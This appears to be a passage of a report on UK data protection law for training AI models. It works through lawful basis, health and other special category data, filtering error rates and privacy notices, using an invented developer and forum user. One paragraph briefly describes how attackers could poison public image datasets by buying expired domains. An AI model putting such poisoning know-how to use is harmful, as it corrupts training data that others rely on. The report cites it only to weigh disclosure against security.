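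Safeguards can shift the balance, and the October demand for proof matters most here. To show that a safeguard materially reduces a risk, a developer needs to measure the risk with and without it. Suppose Tarnside claims that it deletes private phone numbers. Its staff read a random sample of pages and find 300 such numbers, and its filter then removes 285 of them, or 95%. That is surely a material reduction, but if the remaining 400 million pages contained 40 million phone numbers, 2 million would get through. The LIA should give both the percentage removed and the estimated number missed, because the balance now has to weigh the interests of the people whose numbers got through.

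The safeguard also has to address the particular harm. Deleting phone numbers doesn't protect Ruth, who never gave one. If the harm is that a model might connect her street with her illness, Tarnside would have to show that its method of replacing names and places works on posts like hers, or that the finished model doesn't reproduce them.

The EDPB said in a December 2024 opinion that developers shouldn't confuse mitigating measures with measures the law already requires. Keeping the training set secure, for instance, is a duty with or without a legitimate interests assessment, so it carries less weight as a safeguard. Letting people opt out before training starts, without having to give reasons, goes further than the ordinary right to object. It could therefore fairly count in the developer's favour when its interests are weighed against people's rights, at least for people who hear about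 the opt-out in time.

Even with a favourable LIA, Tarnside needs a further condition to use the information about Ruth's illness, because health data is special category data.

### Weak and strong answers

Continuing the invented case where the loss was large, Tarnside's lawyers might have written either of these.

| Test | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "We have a legitimate interest in developing innovative AI that benefits society." | "We are building an English-language assistant that we will sell by subscription. At this stage we use web pages to teach it language and general knowledge." |
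| Necessity | "Large language models require large amounts of data." | "Excluding forums, people-search sites and children's sites cut our score from 80% to 72%. Restoring forums with names and places replaced brought it to 79.4%. We use that set." |
| Balance | "The data is public and we take privacy seriously, so the impact is minimal." | "Forum users did not expect this use. The worst likely harm is that the model links a person to an illness. On 1,000 health posts, our software missed an identifying detail in 40. We will test the finished model for those details before release." |

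Every sentence in the weak column could appear in any developer's LIA, whatever its data or filters. The strong answers contain claims that could turn out to be false, and the ICO can check them by asking for the trial results or the 1,000 posts. They also contain admissions that a regulator could use against the developer, such as that its software missed 40 posts in 1,000, which is probably one reason lawyers prefer the weaker style.

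The ICO could still reject a strong answer. It might multiply Tarnside's 4% by the number of health posts on 450 million forum pages and decide that too many people remain exposed. But the two sides would then be arguing about the right question, which is how much remaining exposure is acceptable.

### Pre-training, fine-tuning and deployment

Developers call the first and largest round of training pre-training and the later rounds fine-tuning. Deployment means making the model available to users. During the consultation, the ICO said that developing a model and developing an application based on it are different purposes. Osborne Clarke notes that the ICO kept its view on purpose limitation in December 2024. Anthropic's revised policy for non-users fits the ICO's position.

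Separating the stages matters because the argument for using personal data weakens or changes from one to the next. For pre-training, a developer can say that it needs more text than anyone could commission. Fine-tuning takes far less, often thousands or hundreds of thousands of examples, and companies already pay people to write them. If Tarnside wanted to fine-tune its assistant on 50,000 scraped replies from health forums, it would have to explain why it couldn't hire nurses to write 50,000 replies about invented patients. It could say that hiring nurses would cost more, but that isn't a strong argument from a company that spends hundreds of millions on computing.

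In deployment, most of the personal data comes from what users type. The contract basis may well cover answering their questions, but keeping the conversations to train the next model is a new purpose that needs its own justification. For safety testing, developers may need some real private addresses to find out whether a model reveals them, but a few thousand would be plenty.

If a developer writes one legitimate interests assessment (LIA) for all its purposes, the good argument for pre-training obscures the poor one for fine-tuning. A developer could also make the opposite mistake, splitting its purposes into twenty and pasting the same paragraph under each, which would look thorough but give the ICO no useful information.

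### Open release

Some developers, including DeepSeek and Stability AI, have published models that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Publishing a model this way affects the developer's legitimate interests assessment (LIA).

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can block answers that contain private addresses, watch for people trying to extract training data, cut off abusive customers and replace a faulty version overnight. Once it publishes the model, it can't do any of this for copies that other people run. Users can remove the filters, train the model further on data about a particular person, and keep an old version for ever. So in the balancing test, a developer should count only the safeguards built into the model, chiefly what the developer left out of the training data and did to prevent memorisation. An output filter on Tarnside's website doesn't protect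 Ruth from someone running a copy in another country.

Developers often say that their licence forbids misuse. When they made this argument during the consultation, the ICO replied that they would have to demonstrate both that the terms contain effective data protection requirements and that users meet them. It's hard to imagine how a developer would demonstrate that users meet the requirements when a million strangers have downloaded the model.

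Open release benefits other people, and the law allows a developer to weigh their interests, as well as its own, against the risk to people in the training data. Small companies and universities get a model they couldn't afford to train, and outside researchers can examine it for memorised personal data much more thoroughly than they could through a website. These benefits don't reduce the risk to people in the data, however, so a developer that plans to publish its model needs cleaner training data than one that doesn't. It should also decide before training whether to publish, because it can't filter the data afterwards without training again.

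### Is the balance guesswork?

One could still think the exercise is a fiction. The developer is supposed to weigh its interests against those of perhaps billions of people, most of whom it can't identify. Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* describes the scraping behind language models as indiscriminate, and if a company didn't choose what it took, it is hard to see how it could have considered the people concerned. The company also writes the LIA itself, and it would be surprising if many developers concluded that they should not train their model.

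The law has never required anyone to know each person affected. Road engineers set speed limits without meeting the drivers, using what they know about types of road and accident. A developer can likewise sample its data to estimate how many pages concern children or health, and measure how often its filters fail. It can also ask people for their views, which the UK GDPR requires controllers to do, where appropriate, when they carry out a data protection impact assessment. A survey of 2,000 adults about forum posts would cost very little compared with a training run. When a developer says its balancing is guesswork, it often hasn't tried to gather this evidence.

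The necessity test also rules out some data before the balancing test begins. In the example, Tarnside dropped the people-search sites and the children's sites because it didn't need them, without having to put a value on a child's privacy. If a developer can't carry out the balancing test, it can't legally rely on legitimate interests, since it bears the burden of proof.

That reply deals with the facts but not, I think one has to admit, with the weighing itself.

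## Handling health, religion and other special category data

Article 9 of the UK GDPR bans the use of special category data unless one of ten listed conditions applies. The ban covers data that reveals a person's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, and data about health, genes, sex life or sexual orientation. It also covers biometric data, such as face scans, when someone uses it to identify people. Legitimate interests isn't one of the ten conditions, so even a flawless legitimate interests assessment (LIA) doesn't entitle Tarnside to use Ruth's sentence about multiple sclerosis.

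A developer isn't exempt from the ban because only a little of its training set is sensitive. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a dispute between Meta and the German competition authority. It held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in one block and can't separate them, the ban covers the whole block even if only one item is sensitive. The ruling doesn't bind British courts. Read literally, it would make almost any large scrape of the web unlawful unless the developer met a legal condition for processing sensitive data, because a crawler that copies a billion pages will collect information about someone's health.

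### Which conditions could cover web-scale training

Most of the ten conditions concern particular settings, such as employment, medical treatment and court cases. Four are general enough to be worth testing: explicit consent, data that the person has made public, research and substantial public interest.

Explicit consent requires a clear statement from the person, and a developer can't ask Ruth for one, just as it can't ask her for ordinary consent. The condition works for small datasets that a developer builds deliberately. For example, a developer could pay 500 people with multiple sclerosis to write about their daily lives and have each of them sign a statement. It could also ask its chatbot's users for permission to train on their health conversations, but a user who writes about her mother's dementia can't consent on her mother's behalf.

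The condition for data that a person has "manifestly made public" covers some of what web scraping collects. It clearly covers an MP's mention of being gay on a personal website. But the person concerned has to be the one who made the information public. A forum reply about somebody's sister doesn't count, and a newspaper report of a footballer's illness counts only if the footballer announced it. In the Meta case, the EU court also asked whether the person had knowingly chosen to let an unlimited number of people see the information. Ruth wrote about her own illness on a forum that anyone could read, and a crawler would copy her post whether or not she knew it was public. The condition may well cover the post if she knew, but it probably doesn't if she thought only members could see it.

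A lawyer could apply this condition to one page at a time, but a developer has billions of pages. The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping give the example of a company that trains a text model only on pages whose subjects have manifestly made the content public. The board thinks such a company would generally pass the balancing test if it also added various safeguards. It is hard to see how a real developer could show that its pages meet the condition. Its best option is probably to sort sites by type, treating politicians' official pages as covered and support groups as not, and to record its reasons.

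Research looks more promising since the 2025 Act, which counts commercial work as scientific research, but for special category data the work must also be in the public interest. *Are we moving towards a more permissive UK framework* (O'Brien, Bickerton and Llewellyn, 2026) adds that research must produce results or knowledge that people outside the organisation can apply, even if the organisation never publishes them. A university that trains a small model on patients' posts to study how people describe pain could meet these requirements. A company that trains a commercial assistant and keeps its methods secret probably couldn't. A developer that gives its model away with a detailed technical paper has a stronger case than that company but a weaker one than the university.

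The Act's safeguards are a further obstacle, because they let researchers keep using collected personal data in identifiable form only if the research wouldn't work otherwise. Tarnside's own trials would count against it, since its model did nearly as well with names and places replaced.

The Data Protection Act 2018 limits "substantial public interest" to 23 specific conditions, including preventing fraud, safeguarding children and journalism. None of them covers building a general-purpose model. One allows organisations to monitor equality of treatment between groups. A developer could use it to hold a modest collection of labelled data on ethnicity, religion or health and test whether its model treats people differently, but the condition would not justify a training set. Ministers can add conditions through regulations that Parliament approves. If the ICO's talks with the government lead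 to a change in the law, adding a condition would be one of the easier ways to make it.

### What the ICO has said

The ICO addressed special category data fairly late. Its 2024 consultation didn't specifically consider the subject, though A&O Shearman reported that the ICO was already scrutinising how generative AI developers used such data. The ICO's June 2025 strategy mentioned it explicitly. Mondaq's *UK Information Commissioner's Office launches AI and Biometrics Strategy* said there was debate at the time about which Article 9 condition might apply to data that developers gather incidentally, and called on the ICO to clarify.

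According to DIGIT, the October 2026 report includes the ICO's position on how developers can lawfully use special category data, which suggests that the ICO thinks some lawful use is possible. DIGIT, Poireault and Privacy Laws & Business don't name the conditions that the ICO accepts or mention whether it treats deliberate and incidental collection differently. Anyone who has to rely on the position needs the wording of the ICO's report.

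The best hint comes from Jameson, who finds that the ICO's expectations broadly align with the EDPB's but differ on special category data and documentation, and who calls special category data "a known problem without a solution". The ICO is therefore unlikely to have simply adopted the EDPB's approach to incidental collection, and a British developer would be unwise to assume that it has.

Apple has promised to document its exclusion filters, and the ICO demands proof that safeguards work. Together, these suggest that a developer should be able to state what its filter screens for and how often it fails. Article 9 is surely one of the unresolved "boundaries of the law" that the ICO mentions, but doesn't list, in a passage quoted by Privacy Laws & Business. A developer that filters carefully still can't be sure that it complies, because the law has no condition that clearly covers the data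 its filter misses.

### The ruling in GC and Others

The EDPB's answer to this problem comes from a case about search engines. Four people had asked Google to remove links from the results for their names. The linked pages included a satirical montage about a politician's private life, an article that named someone as a public relations officer of the Church of Scientology, and reports of a conviction for sexual offences. Google refused, the French regulator declined to intervene, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case, known as GC and Others, in September 2019.

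The court held that the Article 9 ban applies to search engines, but only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Read literally, the ban would make search engines illegal, because Google has no condition that covers every page about somebody's religion and can't check each page before indexing it. In practice, the operator's duty arises when a person asks it to remove a link. It must then check the page and usually remove the link, unless, for example, the person made the information public or the link is strictly necessary for other people's freedom of information.

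Most British courts must still follow the ruling when they interpret the same words in UK law, because it predates the end of the Brexit transition, though the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court may depart from it. It therefore carries more weight in Britain than the 2023 Meta ruling. How far it applies beyond search engines is unsettled in both UK and EU law.

In its draft, the EDPB suggests that the reasoning can also be relevant to a developer that scrapes the web, if the developer can show four things:

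- Its processing has relevant similarities with that of a search engine.
- It collects special category data only incidentally and residually, meaning that it doesn't want the data but some gets through despite its efforts.
- It is difficult or impossible to assess whether, and to what extent, the collection includes such data, and therefore to prevent it.
- It takes measures, within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities, to prevent the data from spreading.

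The measures cover the whole life of a model. Before scraping, the developer must apply the limits on collection that the EDPB offers as options for personal data in general, such as skipping social networks that mainly minors use. After scraping, it must immediately delete any special category data it finds, and do the same when someone sends a plausible request. During development, it must test whether outsiders can extract such data from the model and add filters to the output. Once the model is in use, whoever runs it must constantly monitor the output and block any special category data that appears. The court asked much less of Google, which didn't have to filter anything before indexing it.

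Read strictly, the requirement that the assessment be difficult disadvantages developers that follow good practice by checking their data. A developer that reads a random sample of its pages can estimate quite well how much sensitive data it holds, so it no longer meets the requirement, while a developer that never looked still does. The EDPB presumably means that nobody can tell which pages are sensitive before collecting them, and the final version would be better if the EDPB stated this.

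### Is a model like a search engine?

Google and Tarnside collect data in much the same way. Both use crawlers that copy pages indiscriminately. Neither company wrote the pages, and neither can check a billion of them in advance for mentions of illness. Tarnside arguably has the better excuse, because it has no interest in who has multiple sclerosis, whereas a search engine exists to show people what a page contains.

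The similarity is weaker after collection. The court could let Google's duty begin only when someone makes a request because such requests work. A person can search for her own name, see the link and ask Google to remove it, and Google can do so without changing the page. Ruth can't search Tarnside's training set. If she found out that it included her post, Tarnside could delete the post from the set, but the EDPB accepts that a developer can't easily delete personal data from a trained model. The model also keeps whatever it has memorised after the forum takes the page down, whereas a search result soon disappears.

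Output filters block an answer without changing the model, which makes them the closest thing a developer has to removing a link. They are a reasonable substitute when the developer runs the chatbot, but not once other people run their own copies of the model. The argument from GC and Others is therefore fairly good for a hosted chatbot, especially one that searches the web, and weak for an openly released model.

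### How lawyers have read the draft

Law firms disagree about how far the EDPB has relaxed the ban. According to Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web*, deliberate use requires an Article 9 condition, but residual collection without one isn't necessarily unlawful. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* gives a similar reading but adds that the developer must be able to demonstrate safeguards before, during and after training. Alston & Bird's *EU Regulators Outline GDPR Requirements for AI Web Scraping* stresses instead that the ban covers even incidental collection. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) mentions both the need for a condition and the search-engine framework.

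Each reading has support. The EDPB says that the ruling isn't a general exemption, but also that the ban applies only within the developer's responsibilities, powers and capabilities if the developer meets the requirements. The best way to combine these statements is probably to treat the full ban as the default, which a developer can narrow only by proving all four points about its own processing. Malcolm Dowden, a data protection lawyer at Pinsent Masons, likewise emphasises that the analysis is case by case.

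Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes the EDPB's admission that developers may not know what they have collected and can't easily make a model unlearn it, but objects that the board doesn't always adjust its demands to reflect these limits. One example is the duty to delete sensitive data on discovery. If Tarnside finds Ruth's post a month after training, deleting it satisfies that duty for the training set but doesn't change the model.

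The EDPB took comments from 8 July to 30 October 2026, so the guidelines were still a draft when the ICO published its report. IAPP's *Thought for the week* expected small but important clarifications in the final version and no major redesign.

EU legislators may settle the matter first, though an EU amendment wouldn't change the UK GDPR. The European Commission has proposed adding an exemption to the EU GDPR for incidental and residual special category data in AI development, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor gave their opinion on the package on 11 February 2026, according to Harbottle & Lewis' *Data protection update*. The proposal counts slightly against the EDPB's reading of GC and Others, because a new exemption would hardly be necessary if existing law clearly allowed such collection. But legislators often write into law what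 a court has already implied.

### What a filter misses and what it throws away

Every version of the argument depends on filtering, which works less well than a 95% success rate suggests. In an illustrative example, Tarnside has 1 billion documents, of which 2%, or 20 million, contain special category data. Its filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the other 980 million. It therefore removes 19 million sensitive documents, misses 1 million, and discards 9.8 million harmless ones. About a third of the documents it removes are harmless, because harmless documents are so much more common that even a small error rate affects millions of them.

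Tarnside can make the filter more or less strict.

| Sensitive documents caught | Harmless documents wrongly flagged | Sensitive documents missed | Harmless documents discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2% | 4 million | 1.96 million |
| 95% | 1% | 1 million | 9.8 million |
| 99% | 5% | 200,000 | 49 million |

Tarnside loses between two and three harmless documents for each extra sensitive one it catches when it goes from 80% to 95%, and 49 when it goes from 95% to 99%. The law doesn't specify where to stop, and "residual" could describe any of the three rows. A developer would find it hard to justify stopping at 80% when reaching 95% loses so few harmless documents, but it could make a serious argument for stopping at 95%.

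Tarnside could lose fewer harmless documents by having a slower, more capable language model reread only the 28.8 million documents that the filter flagged, which are under 3% of the set. If this model restores 90% of the harmless documents and wrongly releases 2% of the sensitive ones, Tarnside would lose 980,000 harmless documents instead of 9.8 million, but miss 1.38 million sensitive ones instead of 1 million. It could then make the first filter stricter, because the second check would restore most of the harmless documents flagged by mistake.

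Tarnside also has to find out that its filter catches 95% of sensitive documents. If its staff read 10,000 random documents, they will find about 200 sensitive ones, of which the filter might have caught 190. With so few examples, the true rate could easily be from 92% to 98%, so the number missed could be from 400,000 to 1.6 million. Checking only the documents the filter let through is slow, because roughly one in a thousand is sensitive. A developer that reports a success rate to the ICO should also report how many sensitive documents its staff read to calculate it.

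### Sensitive facts in ordinary text

The figure of 2% depends on what counts as sensitive. A man who mentions his husband in a hotel review has revealed his sexual orientation, and someone who asks when to break a fast during Ramadan has probably revealed their religion. In a 2022 Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, the EU court held that publishing a partner's name could count as processing special category data because readers could infer the official's sexual orientation from it. The ICO's general guidance is narrower. Under it, the classification depends on how certain the inference is and whether the organisation intends to draw it, so a list of surnames isn't special category data merely because some of them suggest an ethnicity.

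If Tarnside had to count every document that allows such an inference, the share might be 10% instead of 2%. The same filter would then miss 5 million documents, and probably more, because software detects explicit terms such as "multiple sclerosis" much more easily than hints.

Removing documents doesn't stop a trained model from drawing inferences either. The EDPB warns that a model could infer further information about a person by combining data about them with data about other people. Robin Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that GPT-4 could guess attributes such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit comments, and its first guess was correct up to 85% of the time. If Ruth had described only her fatigue, her numb hands and her trouble in hot weather, a model that had learned from medical textbooks might still suggest her diagnosis. Filtering forum posts wouldn't prevent that,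 because the medical knowledge comes from pages that aren't about any particular person. The developer's only options are to train the model not to speculate about the health of identifiable people or to block such answers.

### Losing minority groups' writing

Strict filters remove more of some groups' writing than others'. In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a widely used set of web text whose makers had removed every page containing a word from a list of offensive and sexual terms. The list removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against about 6% of those in white-aligned English. It also removed many harmless pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people. A filter for special category data uses different words, but it would have a similar and stronger effect because it targets text about religion, ethnicity, health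 and sexuality.

Suppose a forum for disabled people accounts for 1 million of Tarnside's documents, and 40% of them contain health data about an identifiable person. The filter removes 380,000 of those. It also wrongly removes perhaps 10% of the other 600,000, because posts about wheelchairs and benefits resemble posts about diagnoses. The forum loses 440,000 documents, or 44%, while Tarnside's whole set loses less than 3%. The resulting model will have less information about living with a disability, and people like Ruth, whom the filter protects, will get worse advice from it.

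Article 9 applies only to personal data, so a developer has to break the link between an illness and an identifiable person but doesn't have to remove the subject of illness. In Tarnside's check of 1,000 health posts (the figures are invented), its software failed to replace an identifying detail in 40. A filter that catches 95% of the same posts would delete 950 and let 50 through. On these figures, replacing details leaves fewer people exposed and keeps all the advice in the posts.

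The comparison makes replacement look somewhat better than it is, because an altered post remains special category data while someone could reasonably work out who wrote it. The EDPB would require Tarnside to delete any such post it finds.

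## Telling people that their data trains a model

Articles 13 and 14 of the UK GDPR require a controller to tell people what it does with their data, whichever lawful basis it relies on. Article 13 applies when the controller collects the data from the person concerned, and Article 14 when it gets the data from somewhere else. If a user asks a chatbot about her mother's dementia and the developer keeps the conversation for training, it must inform the user under Article 13 and her mother under Article 14.

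The required information is nearly the same in both cases. The controller has to say who it is, why it uses the data, and its lawful basis for doing so, including any legitimate interests it relies on. It also has to say who will receive the data, whether the data will leave the country, and how long it will keep it. It has to explain people's rights, including the right to complain to the ICO. Article 14 also requires the categories of data and their source, which someone typing into a chatbot already knows.

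The deadline for telling people depends on where the developer got their data. According to the ICO's *How do we ensure transparency in AI?*, a developer that collects data directly from people must tell them when it collects the data, before it trains a model. If the data came from elsewhere, the developer must tell them within a reasonable period of at most one month, or earlier if it contacts them or passes the data on before then. So a developer that copied Ruth's gardening post on 1 March should have told her by 1 April.

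In practice, no developer has told non-users that their data trains its models, and Article 14, which covers data obtained from other sources, may excuse that. Article 13 covers data collected directly from the person, and requires a controller to tell people how it uses their data unless they already know, with almost no other exceptions. The 2025 Act added one for reusing data in scientific research where telling people would take disproportionate effort, but a developer could rarely rely on it for its own users, because it can reach them through the app. Article 14's exception for disproportionate effort is much wider, so non-users, who know least about the training, have a weaker right to be told about it.

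### The exception for disproportionate effort

A controller doesn't have to inform people under Article 14 to the extent that doing so is impossible or would involve disproportionate effort. Since the 2025 Act, the article has listed three factors that affect whether the effort is disproportionate: the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards the controller applies. All three help Tarnside argue that it doesn't have to inform Ruth, because the training set includes data about tens of millions of other people, her post dates from 2015, and Tarnside replaces her name and street.

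The first factor, the number of people, is awkward because Tarnside chose how many to include. If that number alone were decisive, a company could weaken its duty to inform people by scraping data about more of them. The sensible reading is that the effort must be out of proportion to what the information would be worth to the person. It would be worth more to someone whose address or illness is in the data than to someone whose lawnmower review is.

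A developer that relies on the exception must also take appropriate measures to protect people's rights and interests, including publishing all the information it would have put in a letter. It can choose the other measures, such as removing identifiers, keeping pages for a shorter time or letting people object without giving reasons. The ICO calls this kind of use "invisible processing" in its general guidance, and usually expects a data protection impact assessment for it.

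Two companies that compiled data from public registers have tested the exception. In 2019 Poland's regulator fined Bisnode, a business information company. Bisnode had emailed about 90,000 sole traders but relied on a website notice for roughly 6 million other people because letters would have cost too much. The regulator didn't accept the notice, since Bisnode had these people's postal addresses. More than 12,000 of the people it emailed, or about 13%, objected.

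A British tribunal was more lenient in 2023 with Experian, the credit reference agency. It found that Experian should have told some 5 million people that it had taken their details from public registers for marketing, but didn't make the company write to them because of the cost. It required notices only for people whose data Experian obtained later. The ICO appealed and lost in 2024. Both companies had people's addresses, which AI developers usually don't have.

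### Writing to 30 million people

Suppose, for illustration, that 30 million people in Britain appear in Tarnside's pages, that writing to each of them costs 10p, and that the model costs £300 million to train. Writing to everyone would cost £3 million, or 1% of the training budget. If Tarnside had everyone's address, it would struggle to call the expense disproportionate.

But suppose only 5% of these people, or 1.5 million, have a working email address in the pages. Writing to them would cost £150,000. Tarnside can't ignore them because everyone else is hard to reach, since the exception applies only to the extent that telling people is difficult. It should probably write to them before its software strips the addresses out.

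Tarnside would have to trace the other 28.5 million people to reach them. If a data broker charged £1 a person, tracing and writing to them would cost £31.35 million. If a fifth of the matches were wrong, 5.7 million messages would go to the wrong people, and some would tell a stranger about someone with the same name.

Tracing Ruth to tell her would also be worse for her than not telling her. Tarnside would have to match her first name, street and illness against a marketing database, and would end up with a record that a named woman at a particular address has multiple sclerosis. Under Article 11 of the UK GDPR, a controller doesn't have to collect extra data to identify people merely so that it can comply with the law. Tarnside therefore has a strong case for relying on the exception for Ruth, because of her privacy rather than the £3 million.

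### What public notices can do instead

A page on Tarnside's website technically meets the condition but reaches almost nobody. If 60,000 people in Britain open it in a year, that is 0.2% of the 30 million, and most of those 60,000 are probably customers, journalists and lawyers.

Advertising would do better for the same money. At £5 per thousand views, £3 million buys 600 million views, or 20 for each person in the data. An advert can tell Ruth that old forum posts train chatbots and where to object, though not what Tarnside holds about her. In April 2023, Italy's regulator required a similar campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet as one of its conditions for lifting a ban on ChatGPT.

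Tarnside could also add a search box to its notice, where anyone can enter a website's address and see whether and when Tarnside's crawler copied the site. Ruth would remember the forum even if she has forgotten her post. She could search without proving who she is, and Tarnside wouldn't need to find her. The result would cover the site and not her particular post, but she would still know much more than she does now. Tarnside could send a short notice to the forum's operator as well, which has its members' email addresses but is not obliged to pass the notice on.

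Ruth would still face a separate notice from every developer, although they all crawl much the same web. A shared page or a common technical standard would help, and the ICO has considered something of the kind. Christodoulopoulos, in *The generative AI FM Transparency Challenge*, describes a planned two-day workshop at which developers, academics and others would work out "feasible technical and UX solutions or protocols" for informing people. (UX, or user experience, is the design of what people see and click.)

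Cripps' *Do you agree with the analysis presented in this document?* complains that the ICO repeatedly told developers to be transparent but gave little detail, and few examples, on how to do it. The plan lends some support to this complaint, because the ICO would probably not have needed to convene a workshop if it already knew a method that worked for non-users. The complaint is weaker when applied to the wording of notices, which any developer could improve without help.

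### What was missing from developers' notices

In December 2024 Almond wrote that the consultation responses showed the industry's lack of transparency was harming public trust, and asked developers for information that is accessible and specific. Information can meet one of these requirements without the other, as with a long technical paper that is specific but not accessible to Ruth, or a statement like "we care about your privacy" that is accessible but not specific.

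Press accounts of the October 2026 report don't list the gaps, but the changes that Privacy Laws & Business describes at Anthropic and Apple suggest they concerned purposes, safety measures and filters. A reader who doesn't know what a company filters out can't judge whether her post is likely to be in the training data.

The ICO had already criticised vague descriptions of data sources in its May 2024 consultation paper on individual rights. It said that phrases such as "publicly accessible information" were unlikely to help people work out whether their data was in a training set, or which organisation had it first. That phrase is broad enough to cover newspapers, court lists and teenagers' blogs.

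For users, the information often exists but is hard to find. Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University examined the policies of six American developers in 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all among the ICO's ten. They had to read help pages and supplementary policies as well as the main privacy policies. All six developers appeared to train on users' chats by default, and four appeared to include children's chats. The study looked at the policies from an American legal perspective, so British versions may be better in places.

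A developer can inform its users much more easily than it can inform other people, because it can show users a notice as they type. In 2024, Meta notified adult Facebook and Instagram users in Britain through the apps before it trained on their public posts. A notification like that doesn't reach people who have no account but are described in a friend's posts.

### What a good notice contains

The May 2024 paper contains the clearest public list of what the ICO wants from a developer that can't contact people individually. The developer should publish the sources, types and categories of personal data it uses, explain its purposes and lawful basis for using them, and offer prominent ways for people to exercise their rights. Article 14 also requires it to state how long it keeps the data and who receives it. The demand for "meaningful transparency" in the October report, which Poireault quotes,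 presumably builds on the same items.

Tarnside could replace "We use publicly available information to improve our services" with "Since March 2024 we have copied public pages from forums, blogs and news sites to teach our language models English and general knowledge. These pages can include people's names, opinions and health details. Our legal basis is our legitimate interest in building an assistant that we sell."

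That sentence is long, but it covers the source, categories, main purpose and lawful basis, and Ruth could tell that it applies to her. The full notice would need more information.

| Item | Too vague | Specific enough |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | "Public sources and partners" | "Pages our crawler copied, two licensed news archives and chats from users who have not opted out. Search our list of sites here." |
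| Categories of data | "Information you make available" | "Names, usernames, opinions and life events. Some pages mention health or religion, and our filters miss some of them." |
| Purpose at each stage | "To develop our models" | "Web pages for training sets and first-stage training. Paid writers' answers for later training. A sample of pages for safety tests." |
| Lawful basis | "As the law permits" | "Legitimate interests for web pages. A summary of our assessment is here." |
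| Retention | "As long as necessary" | "We delete copied pages 18 months after we release the model trained on them." |
| Recipients | "Trusted third parties" | "Our cloud provider. We do not publish our training sets or let anyone download our models." |
| Rights | "Contact us with questions" | "To object, give us the page address or the site and your username. You do not need to show that the model repeats your data." |

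Deleting the pages after 18 months doesn't remove what the model has memorised, so Tarnside's notice should also say how long the model will stay in use. In the entry on health, Tarnside publicly admits that it holds data for which it may have no Article 9 condition. Clear wording doesn't solve that problem, and a lawyer may well advise leaving the entry out, but Article 14 requires the notice to list the categories of data.

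A developer can find out whether its notice works with a small survey. The ICO wants evidence that notices work, as Skadden noted, and a well-written page isn't evidence by itself. Suppose Tarnside shows its old notice to 100 people and its new one to another 100, then asks each person whether the company might have copied a forum post they wrote in 2015. If 35 of the first group and 80 of the second answer correctly, Tarnside has evidence that the new notice is better. An outsider could run the same test on any published notice.

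Companies that build products on someone else's model need this information too. A housing charity that uses Tarnside's model for its advice service can't answer a tenant's question about the training data unless Tarnside has told it. In the DRCF's view, developers that keep control of their models should give the companies using them the right information about the model, its training data and its risks.

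### Why developers say little

Developers most often cite trade secrets. The choice and proportions of training data affect how good a model is, and rivals would like to know them. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information, and xAI sued over the requirement on trade secret grounds. The concern is reasonable for exact proportions, filtering code and the contents of licensed collections, but a privacy notice doesn't need any of these. A rival learns very little from being told that Tarnside scraped forums. UK law has no general trade secret exemption from the duty to inform people.

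Security is a good reason not to publish every web address before collecting the pages. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that someone could have tampered with 0.01% of either of two large public image datasets for about $60. The datasets were lists of web addresses, so an attacker could buy expired domains and put new content there for the next person who downloaded the images. This risk is a weak reason for refusing to name kinds of site, or to name large sites after the copying has finished.

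Developers probably withhold their sources more out of fear of being sued than for either of those reasons. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A developer that lists its sources gives every publisher and site owner on the list evidence to take to a lawyer, a risk that a silent competitor avoids. UK data protection law exempts legally privileged material, such as advice from a solicitor, but it doesn't let a company withhold a fact because somebody might sue over it.

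The company that discloses first puts itself at a disadvantage, which a regulator dealing with ten companies at once can solve by asking all of them for the same disclosures. Individual companies can't solve it themselves. This approach would work better if the ICO published what it had asked for.

### The EU's training-data summary

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it trained on, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. Openly released models aren't exempt. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the requirement since August 2026.

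The template divides the data into public datasets, licensed collections, pages the provider scraped, user data, synthetic data and anything else. For scraped pages, the provider names its crawlers, gives the period of collection and lists the top 10% of domains by amount of content, though smaller companies can list fewer. The provider gives the total size of the data only as a broad range, which for text could be from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

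If Tarnside had scraped 20 million domains, it would have to list the largest 2 million. A gardening forum with 50,000 threads would almost certainly be among them, and Ruth could look it up. A personal blog with 30 posts probably wouldn't be, and its author couldn't tell whether Tarnside had left it out of the training set or only out of the list. Sites in ready-made archives can also go unlisted, because a developer that downloads Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, can name the archive instead of listing its sites.

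The summary describes sources better than most privacy notices do, but it is a poor substitute for one. It is mainly meant to help copyright holders, so it doesn't have to give a lawful basis or retention period for personal data, or explain how to object. Tarnside could provide both this information and the sources by linking its privacy notice to the list of domains.

British law does not require equivalent summaries, though people in Britain can read the EU ones. The UK Government's *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence* follows a consultation on four options, one of which combined a copyright exception for data mining with an opt-out and transparency measures. Even if ministers adopted that option, its rules would be designed for copyright holders, and Ruth's interest in her post has little to do with copyright.

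### How open the developers are

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known measure of what AI companies disclose, is compiled by academic researchers who score companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The December 2025 edition, by Alexander Wan and colleagues, covered 13 companies, including six of the ICO's ten (Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI). The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

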